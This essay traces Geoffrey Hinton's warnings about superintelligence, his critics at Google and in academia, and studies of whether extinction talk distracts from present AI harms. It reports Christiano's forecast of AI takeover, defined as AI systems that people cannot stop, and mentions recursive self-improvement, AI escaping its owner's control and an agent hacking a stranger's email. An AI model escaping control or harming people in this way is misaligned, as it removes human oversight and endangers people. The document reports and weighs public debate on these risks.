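Hinton now sounds more certain that machines more intelligent than people are coming soon. In the October interview he said people have "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they are creating. In November he hosted the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety listed for three evenings in Toronto (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Field reported that he said there that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to control it. He compared controlling it to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult".

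His 2023 forecast holds up fairly well against this. Five to 20 years from that May is 2028 to 2043, and a couple of years from October 2026 is late 2028, near the early end of that range. The "year or two" he would not rule out has passed without a takeover. He told Kennedy that AI was close to recursive self-improvement, in which systems develop their own successors without human help, and she reported that superintelligence could follow quickly.

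Christiano, who gave the lectures, went further than his host. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he did not equate takeover with extinction. The line under Wells's headline, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is stronger than the passages he quotes.

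Unlike the coin toss of 2023, Christiano's is a real estimate, with a date, a definition and a condition. Hinton's own wording about extinction has hardly changed. He told Lazarus in May 2023 that there was "a significant chance" of it, and he gave Kennedy the same phrase three and a half years later. He also told her that people could still do many things to prevent it but were putting in nowhere near enough effort.

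## Researchers who objected, and Hinton's reply

Hinton's critics made three independent complaints, which the coverage often treated as one. Some thought he exaggerated the danger, or blamed the technology for what its users might do. Others thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI already does, and that this suited the companies responsible. Several former Google employees, mostly women, said they had raised the alarm years earlier, lost their jobs and received far less attention than he did.

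### Machines or their users

The largest collection of doubts comes from the Science Media Centre, a press office that supplies journalists with scientists' comments. Its *expert reaction to Geoffrey Hinton quits google over risks posed by AI* contains responses from 15 academics at British universities. Duc Pham, an engineer at Birmingham, thought some of the talk of danger was hype and compared generative AI to nuclear power, where the risk comes from what people do with it. Michael Cook of King's College London said GPT-4 had "no autonomy, no independence, and no way of affecting the world outside". Michael Wooldridge of Oxford did not expect it to "crawl out of the computer", and worried more about wrong medical advice and fake news in the coming British and American elections. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield said there was still no evidence that machines would rise against people, but that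 Hinton was "absolutely right" about how people misuse them.

Hinton's claim was about GPT-4's successors, but Cook and Wooldridge responded as if he had said GPT-4 itself was about to take over. Tony Cohn of Leeds disagreed with him more directly. Cohn saw no existential threat even in the medium term, because he thought language models could not reason reliably and predicting the next word might never produce a system that could handle novel situations. That was a sensible doubt in 2023, but models now reason far better than GPT-4 did. Cook's description is also out of date, since it does not fit an agent that can hack a stranger's email.

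The 15 were divided over Hinton. Alan Winfield, who had signed the pause letter, thought he was right to speak out. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said that experts' regrets should alarm policymakers, and Daniele Faccio of Glasgow said that nobody knew which scenario would prevail. James Davenport of Bath thought Hinton had "essentially resigned" because Google and its rivals were releasing technology that was too dangerous, which is close to the motive Hinton had denied on Twitter. The researchers agreed much more on policy. Cook wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm their systems cause, and Cohn wanted an international framework ready in case the long-term risks became real.

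Aidan Gomez was harsher in an Associated Press round-up that Fortune published on 3 May. Gomez runs Cohere, a company that builds language models, and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. He called the fears "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do, and thought talk of models launching nuclear weapons harmed practical policy work. Gomez had an obvious commercial reason to calm people down. But Hinton had invested in Cohere, so if his warning affected that investment at all, it probably put it at risk.

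### The earlier critics at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's small AI ethics team. With several colleagues they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. They argued that text from the web overrepresents dominant points of view, and that models trained on it would repeat and spread its prejudices. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. When researchers asked it to continue a sentence about what "the white man worked as", it suggested a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and the president of the United States, while for "the Black man" it suggested "a pimp for 15 years".

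Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. By her account in The Guardian (2023), she said she would remove the names only if Google explained its objections, and would otherwise resign. Rolling Stone India reports that she said only that she would consider resigning. She also emailed women in Google's AI division, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people, and soon afterwards learned that she no longer worked there. Google says she resigned, but she says it fired her. "Fired" seems the better word, because her offer to resign was conditional and Google chose when she left, while she was on holiday.

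Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper "ignored too much relevant research". In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, after accusing her of downloading files from its systems. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that Dean apologised to staff on the same day for how he had handled Gebru's departure.

On 2 May, Jake Tapper asked Hinton on CNN (2023) whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton first had to tell Tapper that Gebru was a woman. He then said that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his, that it was easier to speak out after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over.

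Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called the comparison "stunning" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. At Google she had organised employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to build machine vision for drones. She left in 2019; she says Google forced her out, while Google says she chose to go. She thinks AI's current harms are existential for the people who suffer them, such as disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She took Hinton to mean, "Those aren't existential to me."

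Hinton used the word to mean the survival of humanity, while Whittaker used it to mean the lives and livelihoods of particular people. In Hinton's sense, the comparison is true almost by definition, since a biased hiring program cannot wipe out the species. But it did not answer Tapper's question, because Hinton could have objected to how Google treated Gebru without thinking her concerns were as grave as his own.

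Whittaker also said she did not remember Hinton supporting her and others when they were organising, and called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that he had not spoken out during a decade in a powerful position at Google. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women "to worry about something farther off".

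Hinton explained his silence to Rolling Stone India that August. He said he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about her case. That is a decent reason for not taking sides over who was at fault, but a weaker one for not discussing whether a company should stop its researchers from publishing unwelcome findings, since he could have done that without knowing the details of her case. His remarks about self-censorship also support his critics because, unlike them, he waited until retirement to speak freely.

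Some of Hinton's critics overstated how similar his concerns were to Gebru's. Thalen, in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, quoted a Twitter user who thought they were "the very same" concerns Gebru had lost her job over. The two overlapped on misleading text, but Gebru had written on Facebook years earlier that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" and was more worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers. Hinton was right that the concerns differed. Whittaker's stronger point was about the treatment of the people who raised them. Hinton left Google on good terms and had more interview requests than he could accept, whereas Gebru lost her job and, according to Thalen, faced a wave of online harassment.

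### Does talk of extinction distract?

Whittaker told Fast Company that worrying about superintelligence was "distracting us from what's real on the ground", above all from a handful of corporations' control of the technology. In an Observer interview on 11 June, she said that anyone who heeded Gebru's warnings would have to change how these companies do business, but people who heeded Hinton's could "sit around a table at Davos and feel scared". She thought his warnings were convenient for the industry because they were about the far future.

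In the same interview, the Observer asked why she had signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. She replied that she did not think they were in "good faith", because the people behind them could unplug the data centres themselves if they wanted a pause. She was talking about the signatories of the two letters, not Hinton's interviews. The charge has some force against the heads of AI companies who signed the extinction statement, but much less against Hinton, who also signed it, or Bengio, since neither had a data centre to unplug.

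Paris Marx, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, blamed the press in *Don't listen to the 'godfather of AI'* (2023) for being "captivated" by the story while AI was strengthening employers against their workers, hurting marginalised communities and damaging the environment. Marx unfairly described Hinton's concern as "a future problem", although Hinton had also warned about forgeries that were already circulating. To document the present harms, Marx linked to three Guardian articles, the oldest from 2017, on subjects such as Australia's "robodebt" scandal and a Dutch court's ruling against a system for monitoring welfare claimants. The Guardian had therefore covered these harms for years, even if the Hinton story displaced them for a week.

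That June, an editorial in Nature suggested how the distraction might work. The image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also lets executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute in New York, said that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to this kind of criticism by asking why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks. That is a good answer to someone who thinks only present harms matter, but an editor must still choose which risks to put on the front page.

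Hinton told Hern that it might be best not to talk about existential risk at all, so as not to distract from questions of ethics and justice. "But then," he asked, "what if because we didn't talk about it, it happens?" He added that solving the ethical problems of today's AI would not necessarily improve humanity's chances of survival.

His question is persuasive only if the danger is reasonably likely, because anyone could ask the same thing about an imaginary disaster. If it is likely, silence would be a terrible policy, even if talking about the danger draws some attention away from other causes. But Hinton may have given up on shared remedies too quickly, since the legal responsibility Cook wanted to place on companies would apply both to a biased hiring program and to a system that escaped its owner's control.

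### Testing the claim

Hinton and his critics all assumed that the distraction was possible. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, later tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

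In the first experiment, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing different kinds of harm. That May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rated how likely the harms were and how great their impact would be. In June another 4,800 Americans answered all three questions.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. People in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

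One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment, so it was probably due to chance, although the third experiment was not an exact repeat because it had no British participants.

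These experiments are good evidence that readers who hear about extinction don't stop caring about bias or job losses. They cannot show how newsrooms or lawmakers behave. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so attention to one risk may leave less for another, but no headline in the experiments took the place of another story. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

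The evidence about lawmakers consists of examples. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Nobody knows what either man would have done without the talk of extinction, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Still, the veto fits poorly with Whittaker's argument, because Newsom worried that the bill could burden the state's AI companies, so this warning was not convenient for them.

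Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want companies to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves little.

### When the Guardian's readers heard from the critics

The Guardian's news report of 2 May contained none of these objections. It quoted a statement from Dean without mentioning Gebru, although he had apologised two years earlier for his handling of her departure. None of the 15 academics from the Science Media Centre appeared in it either.

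Hern's interview of 5 May was better. He reported that Hinton had "come under fire" for not leaving Google sooner, that the company had fired Gebru and that more than 1,200 of its staff had signed a letter opposing her dismissal. When he asked Hinton about the split over priorities, Hinton gave the reply about silence. But Hern quoted none of the critics, and he described the cause of Gebru's dismissal only as a dispute over "a research paper" that grew into a clash about diversity. He left out the fact readers most needed to judge the complaint, which was that she had been writing about large language models two years before ChatGPT came out.

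On 22 May the Guardian published a full interview with Gebru, *'There was all sorts of toxic behaviour'* (Harris, 2023), in which she explained the paper and her dismissal at length. It also included Google's response. Gebru called talk of AI wiping out humanity "extremely distracting", because it "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". The article doesn't mention Hinton. Harris spoke to Gebru while she was in Rwanda for a conference held in the first week of May, so they may have talked before his departure became a big story. The Guardian put the interview in its lifestyle section, where people following the news about AI could easily miss it.

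The Observer published its interview with Whittaker almost six weeks after Hinton's resignation. The interviewer asked her to compare the reception of Gebru's and Mitchell's warnings with that of Hinton's, so a critic could finally answer him by name. In both interviews, the women talked mainly about companies and power. Neither interview included Cohn's argument that Hinton was wrong about what the machines would soon be able to do.
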